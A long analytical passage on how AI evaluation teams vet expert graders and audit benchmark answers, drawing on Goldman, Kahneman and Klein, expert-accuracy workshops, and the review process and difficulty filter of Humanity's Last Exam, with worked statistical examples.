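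It is less clear how many people the breach affected and what the intruder took. According to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, Mercor said in a public notice that the breach affected "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and reported no evidence of fraud. Even one per cent of five million would be 50,000 people. Fortune (2026) reported that hackers had posted samples that appeared to include two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Lawsuits summarised by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre allege that the breach exposed recorded interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor strongly disputes their claims.

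An expert whose face scan is stolen can't replace it like a password, and stolen interview recordings and document scans would also help the next impostor. A professor with a secure salary has little reason to take this risk for part-time work, so heavier checks may drive away the people the team most wants, while those who need the money tolerate the checks.

### Two screens in a row

Every check rejects some qualified people and passes some unqualified ones. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 of them are qualified, and a check passes 90% of the qualified applicants and 15% of the others. Then 90 qualified people and 135 unqualified ones pass, so only 40% of those who pass are qualified. As with the filters on a participant market, this share is low because few applicants are qualified.

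The team now puts the 225 through a second screen with the same rates, whose errors are independent of the first screen's. About 81 of the 90 qualified people pass, along with about 20 of the 135 unqualified, so the share of qualified people rises to 80%. Each screen is six times as likely to pass a qualified person as an unqualified one (0.90 / 0.15 = 6), so it multiplies the odds that a person who passes is qualified by six. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 6 to 9 after the first screen, and reach 36 to 9, or 4 to 1, after the second. A third screen would bring them to 24 to 1, but by then the team would have turned away 27 of its 100 qualified applicants, which is too many to lose in a narrow field.

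The multiplication is valid only if unqualified applicants who passed the first screen are no more likely than other unqualified applicants to pass the second. In practice they usually are more likely, because whatever got them past one screen often gets them past the next. A borrowed identity satisfies the document check, the register and the publication search. A chatbot can get someone through both the interview and the trial task. If half of the 135 unqualified people passed the second screen for such reasons, only 55% of those remaining would be qualified. If all 135 passed, the share would fall to 37.5%, slightly lower than before the second screen, because that screen would have removed nine qualified people and no unqualified ones.

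The checks also overlap in which qualified people they reject. A retired consultant with no institutional email probably has no recent papers either, so a check for papers would reject someone the email check had already excluded. This overlap limits the loss of qualified people, but only slightly makes up for the checks' shared weaknesses. A team with money for one more check should choose one that fails for a different reason from those it already uses. A call to the hospital's switchboard can expose a borrowed identity that the register missed, and a trial question that models get wrong can expose a chatbot.

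### How an outsider can choose between experts

Even if the checks correctly confirm that two graders are gastroenterologists, the two may grade the same AI answer in opposite ways. The engineers who hired them then have to decide whom to believe, with no medical knowledge of their own.

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether one man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman revived the problem in the form the engineers face. He asks how a novice who can't rely on any opinion of his own about the subject could be justified in trusting one expert over a rival. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people in a position to judge them (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

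Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice because they consist largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which belong to the field of expertise and which the novice can't verify. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to check them now or later. The novice can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every point and the other never does, that is some sign that the first has greater expertise, even if the novice can't assess any of the answers. Goldman warns that quickness and smoothness are weaker signs, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. Anyone can now also get quick, smooth answers from a chatbot.

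The number of people who agree with a claim can also be misleading. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his word. Similarly, a rumour is no more credible when a fourth person repeats it if they only heard it from the third.

Credentials are a special case of agreement. Goldman assumes that examiners certify trainees once they have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that the examiners consider fundamental. A medical degree is therefore like an endorsement from the applicant's teachers, given years before anyone asked about this AI answer. If the teachers were wrong about fat and the pancreas, she may well have passed her examinations by agreeing with them. Goldman allows for a weak sense of "expert" in which someone knows the evidence and the leading opinions thoroughly but is largely wrong about the main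 questions, and such a person could have excellent credentials.

For expert overseers, the vendors' secrecy removes much of the evidence about interests and track records, which leaves mostly credentials and talk.

Goldman's novice is like a juror choosing between two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. A credential is rather like proof that a witness was there, and a trial task is more like an eyesight test. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on the problem in this form. Research teams can often avoid it because they can do more than watch two experts disagree. They can set questions with known answers, or ask specialists to appraise one another, as First Proof did when authors named suitable referees.

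### Practice and feedback

Goldman explains what a credential is evidence of, but not in which occupations long training produces good judgement. Kahneman spent his career studying the errors of confident professionals, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and nurses who made excellent decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but mostly agreed.

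Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, signs reliably connected with what happens next, and the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, using cues that researchers later identified and taught to new nurses. Stock traders have no comparable cues, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback has to be immediate and accurate.

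People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often thought he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

Kahneman and Klein also cite a review by James Shanteau, which found expertise among physicists, mathematicians, astronomers, accountants and livestock judges, and poor performance among clinical psychologists, stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. The result for personnel selectors should concern anyone who interviews experts for a living. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being expert at some of a profession's tasks but not others, and they regard it as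 the rule. For example, an auditor who is reliable on unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, though the same professional qualification covers both tasks.

So a skilled clinician may be an unskilled grader. A gastroenterologist sees at the next appointment whether her patient has gained weight. If she grades two hundred AI answers for a client with a code name, she may never learn which of her verdicts were wrong, so she has little chance to improve. The theory applies more to quick judgements than to slow ones, such as a mathematician's line-by-line check of a proof, which doesn't rely on intuition alone. But the rater whose time limit fell to 15 minutes must have relied a good deal on first impressions. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor indication of accuracy, so she couldn't have judged her accuracy by how certain she felt.

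### Whether respected experts are more accurate

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether highly regarded experts give better answers. In 2010 they ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people who worked in medicine, epidemiology, animal and plant health, ecology and conservation. Some were near-beginners, and others had fifty years of experience or more than 200 publications.

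At each workshop, participants briefly introduced themselves, then privately rated themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well they would do in a test on the meeting's topic. Each person's status was the average rating the others gave them. Participants then answered five to ten factual questions, whose answers the organisers had taken from unpublished results, regulators' databases and similar sources. For each question, they wrote down a lowest plausible value, a highest one, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the truth. In most workshops they then saw the whole group's estimates, discussed them, and answered again in private.

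The researchers scored the best guesses by putting all the answers to a question on a common scale and taking the logarithm of the ratio between the estimate and the truth, so that one wild guess could not dominate. A perfect score was zero. The table gives the correlations of a participant's status with qualifications and with error. A negative correlation with error means that the more respected people were closer to the truth.

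| Workshop | People | Status and qualifications | Status and error, before discussion | Status and error, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine, Melbourne | 21 | 0.56 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Biosecurity, Christchurch | 24 | 0.06 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog biology, Melbourne | 13 | 0.02 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health, Canberra | 25 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis, Sydney | 20 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
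| Weed ecology, Melbourne | 14 | 0.07 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

Participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Self-ratings correlated with others' ratings at 0.68 to 0.94, even where participants had met only minutes before. In every workshop, people with more years of experience tended to have higher status. But none of the correlations between status and error was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to identify the accurate people is to test them.

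That is a little stronger than the figures support. With twenty people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, and the Sydney group narrowly missed this. Nine of the twelve correlations are negative, and roughly pooling the six workshops gives about −0.19 before discussion and −0.18 after. So respected people probably were slightly more accurate, but status would account for less than 4% of the variation in error. A test of five to ten questions is also a noisy measure of ability, which pulls the correlation towards zero.

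Organisers had already chosen the participants for their training and experience, and the researchers note that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople do. The workshops therefore don't show whether credentials separate professionals from the public, which is how most recruiters use them. They do suggest that reputation is a poor way to pick the best among professionals.

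Burgman and colleagues correlated accuracy with peer ratings, not with degrees. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a later study that used questions about the Great Barrier Reef, came closer to comparing credentials directly. Its 41 participants with the title of professor or doctor were not clearly more accurate than the others. Age, employer and how people were recruited (through an advert, a conference or the organisers' own contacts) made no clear difference either. The 54 people with at least one publication were somewhat better calibrated, meaning that their ranges contained the truth about as often as they expected. With 76 participants, only seven of them recruited by advert, the study could easily have missed modest differences.

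Experience matters more in some trades. *The Scientific Basis and Advantage of Human Experiential Assessment* found that, among assessors who judge the quality of schisandra berries, a Chinese medicine, those with longer careers were more accurate and made more reproducible judgements, while education made no detectable difference. Kahneman and Klein's conditions would predict this, because the berries are static, their size, pulp and colour are visible, and an assessor handles a great many of them.

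### Consistency without an answer key

Every test so far needs correct answers, and at the edge of a field there may be none. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, named after a statistician and two psychologists, measures something that doesn't need them. An expert should give different verdicts on different cases and the same verdict when the same case comes round again. The index is the ratio of the two:

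index = discrimination between cases / inconsistency on repeated cases

If a reviewer scores *k* cases *m* times each, discrimination can be measured as *m* times the variance of the *k* average scores, and inconsistency as the average variance among the *m* scores for the same case. The ratio of discrimination to inconsistency will be near 1 over many cases for someone who scores at random. In this invented example, three reviewers give three AI proofs marks out of ten, then score them again some weeks later. Proof 1 is the worst and proof 3 is the best.

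| | Proof 1 | Proof 2 | Proof 3 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 2, then 3 | 5, then 6 | 9, then 8 | 36 |
| Reviewer B | 4, then 7 | 6, then 3 | 5, then 8 | 0.4 |
| Reviewer C | 9, then 8 | 6, then 5 | 2, then 3 | 36 |

Reviewer A's average scores are 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5. Their variance is 9, which makes discrimination 18, and inconsistency is 0.5. Reviewer B's scores for the same proof differ by three points every time, and her average scores hardly differ between proofs, so the team can drop her without knowing which proof is right.

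Reviewer C ranks the proofs in exactly the wrong order but gets the same index as Reviewer A because he is perfectly consistent. He might be rewarding length or a confident tone. A high index shows that a reviewer is responding to something in the cases, but not whether it is the right thing.

A low index is more informative, since nobody can be reliably right while contradicting themselves. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which 29 clinicians classified patients as psychotic or neurotic from their personality test profiles. Lewis Goldberg built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgements and applied it to new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, and their only advantage was consistency. Consistency can be hard to test because a mathematician will remember an interesting proof, so the team has to wait or disguise the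 proof before asking her to grade it again.

### Credentials or tests

Credentials are public, easy to check even where no answer key exists, and hard to acquire. An impostor can't spend eight years on a doctorate to get work that pays $90 an hour without becoming qualified. But a credential records what examiners thought of a person, perhaps decades ago, across a field much wider than the question at hand. An impostor can also use someone else's credential. And if the workshops are any guide, professional standing does little to predict which professional in a group is right.

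Testing measures ability directly, and it would admit people whom credentials overlook, such as the two unusually able participants whom Bowman and colleagues excluded from their group of non-experts. But somebody has to write the test. Burgman and colleagues ask who would set the questions, where the answers would come from and how many questions it would take. They answer that whoever needs the facts has a mandate to run the test, and that unpublished results and data from other places can supply the answers. They also expected experts to resist, yet only one participant in 124 refused to let the researchers use their estimates. But those participants had come to a workshop run by colleagues, and wrote their answers by hand in a room with a facilitator. A senior professor may be less willing to be tested by a contractor firm, and an expert who takes an unsupervised test at home can use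 a chatbot, in which case the score doesn't measure her ability alone.

On the evidence, credentials are better for deciding whom to invite, and tests are better for deciding how much weight to give each person's verdict. Physicists chosen for a panel by their credentials could test one another without an outside examiner. Each member would bring one solved but unpublished problem, as First Proof's contributors did, and the others would attempt it under supervision before anyone reviewed a question for the benchmark. This would take each member a day or two, which is probably why so many teams check only diplomas.

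## Fields with few experts

A panel whose members test one another needs several people able to attempt the same problem, and a narrow field may have only a few. A doctorate in the broad discipline is often not enough. The ten problems in First Proof's second batch came from ten areas of mathematics, including metric geometry, computability theory and von Neumann algebras. A specialist in one of these may not know the standard results of another, and so may not notice when a proof misuses them. The organisers wanted three specialists for each problem. Abouzaid and colleagues needed several rounds of invitations to find them, even though the problems' authors had suggested names.

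An expert who shares a topic with the item may still know the wrong part of it. *MERIT* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a paper that proposes a new training algorithm and tests it on instruction-following benchmarks. A benchmark specialist can judge the tests, but only an optimisation expert can judge the algorithm, which is the paper's main contribution. A search for shared topics may rate the two experts equally.

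### Matching people to items

The cheapest method is to ask experts to tick their subjects on a form. How well this works depends on how specific the categories are, since "gastroenterology" covers both doctors who treat the pancreas and doctors who have rarely dealt with it since training. Labels also vary between institutions. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, took its list of subfields from the websites of leading universities and had to use software to group different names for the same area.

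Large scientific conferences have the same problem with thousands of papers. *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (2023) describes their usual solution, in which software scores each pair of reviewer and paper by how similar the paper's text is to the reviewer's past publications. Organisers may adjust the scores using the subjects reviewers chose and their "bids", which mark the papers they would like to review. Bidding uses what reviewers know about their own limits, but it also lets them choose easy papers or papers by their friends.

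Yang and colleagues tested publication matching against researchers' ratings of their own expertise. They counted how often each method ranked a pair of candidates in the same order as the ratings, which would happen half the time by chance. Their own method matched the ratings for 78% of pairs, an older system that compares word frequencies for 70%, and two general-purpose language models for only about 60%. In a separate test, a language model used to classify reviewers as suitable or unsuitable approved 96% of the suitable ones, but only half of the people it approved were suitable.

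Their method starts with a list of three to six kinds of expertise needed to review the paper, with one or two marked as core. A reviewer qualifies if their past publications show at least one core kind and at least one other. A research team could draw up this list by hand. For the question about fat and pancreatic cancer, the core item would be enzyme replacement, and the others might be clinical nutrition and cancer care. A surgeon who had published only on removing tumours would not qualify.

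Yang and colleagues tested their method on computer science alone, where it got only 78% of comparisons right. It gives a minor author of a paper as much credit as the lead author, and it ignores whether the reviewer is available or has a conflict of interest. In a field with few experts, it can also rank someone first when nobody on the list can judge the item.

### Questions tailored to each expert

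Researchers who want to compare a model with human experts can give each expert only the questions in their own area. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave expert biologists sets of questions tailored to their areas for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and their median score was below 31%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a median expert score of 33% on SecureBio's molecular biology test, which has 200 multiple-choice questions that can have more than one correct option. Those experts also answered only questions relevant to their expertise.

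These scores are low for specialists answering questions in their own fields, but they are a demanding standard for a model, which has to answer every question. If the biologists had received questions at random, they would probably have scored lower, and the model would have looked better by comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, therefore calls for developers to disclose whether people answered only questions that matched their expertise or a random subset.

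Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) built *SciPredict*, a set of 405 questions based on experiments published after March 2025 in 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. Respondents read a description of an experiment and predict its outcome. A separate group of experts, three-quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions matched to their specialisms and got about 20% right. The 15 models tested scored between 14% and 26%.

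The experts were matched to questions more loosely than this suggests. The published percentages for degrees, countries and fields all fit a group of 39 people, which would include seven physicists for nine subfields of physics. Sehwag and colleagues say that people answered questions within their area of active research, but their table of who covered what lists zoology among the specialisms for particle physics and for quantum physics. A physicist may also have had a zoology degree, but readers can't tell. Better-matched experts might have scored more than 20%.

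The experts were much better than the models at knowing which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy was about 5% on questions they rated impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' ratings had no such relation to their accuracy. This suggests that letting experts decline an item, and paying them for the minutes they spent deciding, would be an inexpensive safeguard.

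### The price of a second opinion

Suppose a benchmark has 2,500 questions, and its makers want two experts to solve each one without seeing the reference answer. At two hours per attempt, this takes 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work for one person. At $85 an hour, it costs $850,000. *ABC-Bench* (2026) paid biologists with programming experience $200 for each task they finished, with a limit of five hours. At that price, the 5,000 solutions would cost $1 million.

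The makers could instead ask two reviewers to spend five minutes each on every question, reading it with its answer and rationale. Humanity's Last Exam let its reviewers stop checking after five minutes. The reviews would take about 417 hours and cost about $35,000, one twenty-fourth as much.

In five minutes, a reviewer can notice that a question is ambiguous, off topic or answered in the wrong units. They don't have time to repeat a long calculation, so they will usually miss a mistake partway through. A reviewer who follows the author's reasoning is also unlikely to find a second correct answer or a case that the author overlooked.

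Errors can survive even when experts check every step. Hard2Verify is a collection of 200 AI-written solutions to mathematics problems, in which experts labelled each step right or wrong. They found no wrong step in 42 solutions. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the collection and overturned five of those 42 verdicts, and a human expert confirmed the changes.

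One of the five solutions concerned a large rectangle divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. The rest of the proof depended on the plausible but false claim that every cut must then run right across the large rectangle. A sketch is enough to refute it. If a square is cut in half horizontally and only the lower half is then cut vertically, the vertical cut stops in the middle of the square. Only the two lower rectangles have a corner there, because the point lies partway along the upper one's side.

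Independent solving would catch more of these errors, but it works badly on the hardest questions. If specialists are right a third of the time, as on the molecular biology test, two who work independently will both be right on only about one question in nine. Most of their disagreements with the reference answer will be their own mistakes. The $850,000 would then buy a long list of mismatches without showing which ones matter. Having each solver read the author's rationale afterwards and say where the two solutions differ would help, though it would take longer.

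### Checking a random sample

The makers can estimate how many reference answers are wrong without checking them all. They could draw 200 of the 2,500 questions at random and have two experts solve each, which would take 800 hours and cost $68,000. If the experts conclude that 20 of the 200 answers are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. But the experts must be able to judge every question in the sample. Auditors have sometimes left physics problems unchecked because they lacked specialists, and an estimate that skips such questions applies only to the easier fields.

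*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 2,000 laboratory protocols, each with one deliberate error for an AI system to find and repair. To check the benchmark, five reviewers with doctorates and roughly three to five years of laboratory experience examined a sample of 400 protocols, 100 for each type of error. They checked whether the error was of the stated type and in the stated place, whether the reference correction made scientific sense, and whether the rest of the protocol was unchanged. The reviewers received $5 per protocol, which would pay for three and a half minutes of work at $85 an hour.

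Li and colleagues describe the procedure but give no count of the faults it found, and the count is the main thing a sample provides. If the reviewers had found 20 faulty items among the 400, about 80 more would probably remain among the 1,600 that nobody read. If they had found none, the makers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 15 of the 2,000 were faulty, assuming that the reviewers miss nothing. (With no errors in *n* random items, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*.)

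### Checking only what a model got wrong

By checking a sample, researchers can estimate how many errors a dataset contains, but they find only a few of them. To find more, they often send experts the items on which a good model disagrees with the reference answer. But the error rate of the whole dataset is hard to estimate from those items.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, 50 have a wrong reference answer, so the true error rate is 5%. A model answers 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly. On the 50 faulty ones, it gives the same wrong answer as the reference five times and a different answer 45 times.

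| | Model marked wrong | Model marked right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer correct | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Reference answer wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

Experts who check only the 235 apparent failures will find 45 wrong reference answers, or 19%. Quoting this as the dataset's error rate overstates the true rate almost fourfold. If *e* is the true rate, and the model fails a share *a* of the questions with wrong reference answers and a share *b* of the rest, the error rate among its failures is *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*). This equals *e* only when *a* and *b* are equal, but a good model fails questions with wrong reference answers far more often than the rest.

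The naive estimate becomes more distorted as models improve. With a model that answers 95% of the sound questions correctly, nearly half of the failures would come from faulty questions, even though the dataset hasn't changed. A better model therefore also makes the search for errors more efficient.

Dividing the 45 errors by all 1,000 questions gives 4.5%, which is slightly too low because it counts every question the model got "right" as sound. It misses five errors where the model's answer repeats the author's misconception, such as the common belief about fat.

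The remedy is to check all the failures and a random sample of the apparent successes. If experts check a fifth of the 765 (153) and find one error, they should count it as five. Adding those five to the 45 gives an estimate of 50, which is exactly right here, though an estimate based on one error is very uncertain. The audit of an AI judge's verdicts on proofs followed the same principle.

### Letting models reject bad solutions first

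A model can also read solutions before the experts do and throw out the bad ones. This is most useful when AI systems produce many attempts at a hard problem and few of them are right.

Nie and colleagues describe such a filter by two rates. The false negative rate is the share of valid solutions that the filter rejects. The true negative rate is the share of invalid solutions that it rejects; the rest reach the experts. Passing an invalid solution wastes a few hours of an expert's time, while rejecting a valid one may lose a discovery without anyone knowing. They therefore set a low limit on the false negative rate, such as 5%, and then try to make the true negative rate as high as possible. They call this one-sided verification.

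If *p* is the share of solutions that are valid, the number an expert must read for each valid one that survives is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − true negative rate) / (*p*(1 − false negative rate))

If one solution in twenty is valid, an expert working without a filter reads 20 solutions on average to find a valid one. A filter that rejects 5% of the valid solutions and 58% of the invalid ones reduces this to 9.4.

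The simplest filter has a model judge a solution 16 times and rejects it if enough of the verdicts are negative. Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, uses a proposer and a validator. The proposer looks for possible errors in the whole solution, then in each half and each quarter. The validator then classifies each proposed error separately, 16 times, as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects the solution if any single error gets enough votes as serious. The reasoning is that it's easier to check whether a particular step fails than to search a long proof for one that might.

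They tested it on solutions whose validity was already known. They used weak models to imitate problems at the edge of a model's ability. The table gives their results for one of these models, gpt-oss-120b, with the false negative rate held to 5%.

| Share of invalid solutions rejected | Putnam (student competition) | Hard2Verify | First Proof (research problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 38% | 69% | 36% |
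| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |
| Valid and invalid solutions in the test | 50 and 58 | 37 and 163 | 35 and 59 |

Compared with voting, OSVerify cut the number of invalid solutions left for experts by 46% on average, and by 57% with the trained validator. The gain was smallest on research problems, where experts are scarcest.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection threshold using the same solutions on which they measured the result, whereas a real user has to set it in advance. The researchers tried setting it in advance for the Putnam problems, using 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions (78%) and two of the 50 valid ones (4%), while voting under the same rule rejected nothing. This is good evidence that the method works on competition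 problems, but with only 50 valid solutions, the true share of valid solutions wrongly rejected could be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. The researchers didn't repeat the test on the research problems.

With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions still held after correction. OSVerify also checked the work of an AI system that proved three open statements in the Langlands program, a major area of number theory and geometry.

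The 5% limit is an average over all valid solutions, so the rate could be much higher for unusual ones. A filter may well reject an argument like the new approach to stochastic differential equations that impressed First Proof's referees, because it is unfamiliar. The team should therefore send the experts a random sample of the rejected solutions too.

First Proof also tried to save its referees' time by penalising bad proofs. In the third batch, a wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). If a wrong proof loses as many points as a correct one earns, a system gains on average only by submitting proofs that are more likely right than wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that one system, Siege, declined five of the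 ten problems and solved three of the other five. Each submission had two or three referees, so the five it declined spared the mathematicians at least ten reports.

### Reviewers who know the author

In a small field, the people qualified to check a question often know the person who wrote it. In First Proof, the people who wrote the questions suggested referees and gave quick opinions that helped the editors decide whether an AI solution needed two graders or three. Animal names such as Ocelot and Badger hid the identities of the AI systems, but they don't prevent a referee from trusting a colleague's own proof because of the colleague's reputation.

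A reviewer's closeness to the problem also has advantages. Several AI solutions to one problem copied phrases and even labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it, and a reader who didn't know that paper could easily have missed the copying.

Some experts in small fields also have ties to the systems under test, which are harder to excuse. *From Solvers to Research* surveys AI mathematics, including First Proof's results, and discloses that nine of its authors helped develop or lead one of the four systems in the second batch. First Proof asked its problem authors not to work or consult for AI companies between March and September 2026. Every such rule shrinks the pool of experts further. *BioEVAL* avoided the problem by selecting subfields where several expert groups could review independently, but this leaves out the narrowest subfields.

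Adding reviewers helps less when they think alike. If the errors of *n* reviewers have an average correlation *r*, their average verdict is about as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent reviewers. For example, if five reviewers trained under the same professor and their errors have an average correlation of 0.5, they are about as reliable as 1.7 independent reviewers.

Recent papers often rely on small teams of experts. *RMA* (2026), which tested an AI system on First Proof problems, assigned each problem to at least three mathematicians with expertise in its area. *LabCompiler*'s five reviewers covered 400 protocols, so if they divided the work evenly, each judged 80. One reviewer's misunderstanding could then affect a fifth of the audit, regardless of the sample size. At $5 a protocol, having a second reviewer repeat 100 of the reviews to measure how often the two disagree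 would cost $500.

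## How pay and selection rules shape expert-written questions

A benchmark with thousands of questions needs far more writers than a small panel can supply, and outside writers need an incentive to contribute. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built with Scale AI, offered prizes and authorship for questions that AI models failed and reviewers approved. This rule brought in very difficult questions, but it also favoured questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

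### Nearly 1,000 contributors

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) had nearly 1,000 contributors at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. They had to submit each question with a reference answer, a detailed rationale and a subject. Questions had to be either multiple-choice with at least five options or answerable with one short answer that software could compare with the reference. The organisers refused open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction, and wanted graduate-level problems or very specialised facts. One question was how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports.

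The organisers also required contributors to give their name and institution, for accountability and accuracy. This tells readers much more than they learn about a vendor's contractors, but it doesn't verify credentials. More than a hundred contributors appear as independent researchers, and the institutions include a high school and a bank. They also include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models HLE tests. The version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), nevertheless declares no competing interests.

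The prize pool was $500,000. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each, and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. A contributor who spent eight hours on a question that won $500 earned $62.50 an hour, less than many vendors pay. With 2,500 questions in the public set and only 550 prizes, most accepted questions earned no money.

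### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The submission system tested each question on several AI models before it could go to a human reviewer. All questions went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and questions without images also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since a model may pick the correct option by luck. GPT-4o judged whether the models' answers matched the reference answer.

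| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get past the models | Over 70,000 | |
| Submissions sent to reviewers | About 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after the first review round | 6,000 | 46% |
| Final public questions | 2,500 | 42% |

The organisers kept some of the other 3,500 candidates in a private set, to detect models that had trained on the public one. Several attempts may also be versions of the same question, because the organisers encouraged contributors to change a question, for instance by adding options, if a model had reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

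### Two rounds of review

Phan and colleagues give a good reason for adding human review, which is that a question may defeat a model by exploiting its weaknesses without testing any advanced knowledge. The reviewers came from Scale's contractor platform Outlier, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, and all had graduate degrees in their fields. They chose submissions in their own field, scored them and sent comments to the contributors, who could then improve their questions. Each question received one to three reviews.

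For the second round, the organisers picked the reviewers who had given the most thorough feedback. These reviewers could see the earlier comments and scored each question again on a different scale. The organisers made the final decision.

| Score | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Discard as out of scope, unoriginal or spam | Discard for the same reasons |
| 1 | Too easy, or needs major revision | Needs major revision, or the reviewer is unsure |
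| 2 | Borderline difficulty, needs some revision | Needs minor revision |
| 3 | Hard enough, but below graduate level | Basic, easy to find online, or artificially difficult |
| 4 | Graduate level or sufficiently hard | Uninteresting, or at least one model got it right |
| 5 | Top-notch | Good enough to include |
| 6 | (not used) | One of the best in its category |
| Unsure | May not fit the guidelines, or the answer may be wrong | (not used) |

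Nearly all of these scores concern difficulty, interest and presentation. Only the "unsure" option in the first round mentions that the reference answer might be wrong, and reviewers were also supposed to use that option if the contributor seemed suspicious.

The instructions did ask reviewers to check that the answer made sense as a possible response. But they excused anyone who lacked the background, or who would have needed more than five minutes to solve the question. The organisers estimated three to five minutes for an average review. (The *Nature* version says that reviewers did not have to verify each rationale in full, but leaves out the five minutes.)

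The organisers could hardly have reviewed the questions much more thoroughly. Reviewing 13,000 questions one to three times each, at three to five minutes per review, takes between 650 and 3,250 hours. Solving every question once, at two hours each, would have taken 26,000 hours. But with such short reviews, the correctness of a hard question depended mainly on its author, who stood to gain up to $5,000 if it was accepted.

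### How a difficulty filter collects wrong answers

Suppose two gastroenterologists each turn the question about fat and pancreatic cancer into a multiple-choice item. One marks the correct option as the answer. The models choose it too, so the filter rejects her question. Her colleague shares the common misconception and marks "avoid fatty food" as the answer. The models again choose the correct option, but the software counts them as wrong and passes his question on to the reviewers.

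To see how much this matters, let *e* be the share of submitted questions with a wrong reference answer, and *s* the share of sound questions that the models solve, so that the filter removes them. Assume for now that no model ever matches a wrong answer. All the wrong questions then survive, along with a share 1 − *s* of the sound ones, and wrong questions make up

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*))

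of the survivors. Out of 1,000 submissions with 50 wrong answers, models that solve 70% of the other 950 leave 285 sound questions, so 50 of the 335 survivors (14.9%) are wrong. Models that solve 90% leave only 95 sound questions, and the share rises to 34.5%.

| Wrong among submissions | Wrong among survivors, *s* = 50% | *s* = 70% | *s* = 90% | *s* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
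| 5% | 9.5% | 14.9% | 34.5% | 51.3% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 27.0% | 52.6% | 69.0% |

Auditors who check only a model's failures face the same distortion, but they can still sample the rest of the dataset. A difficulty filter discards the questions that models solve, so the distorted sample becomes the benchmark. Repeating the procedure with better models makes the distortion worse, because it rejects more of the sound questions but no more of the wrong ones.

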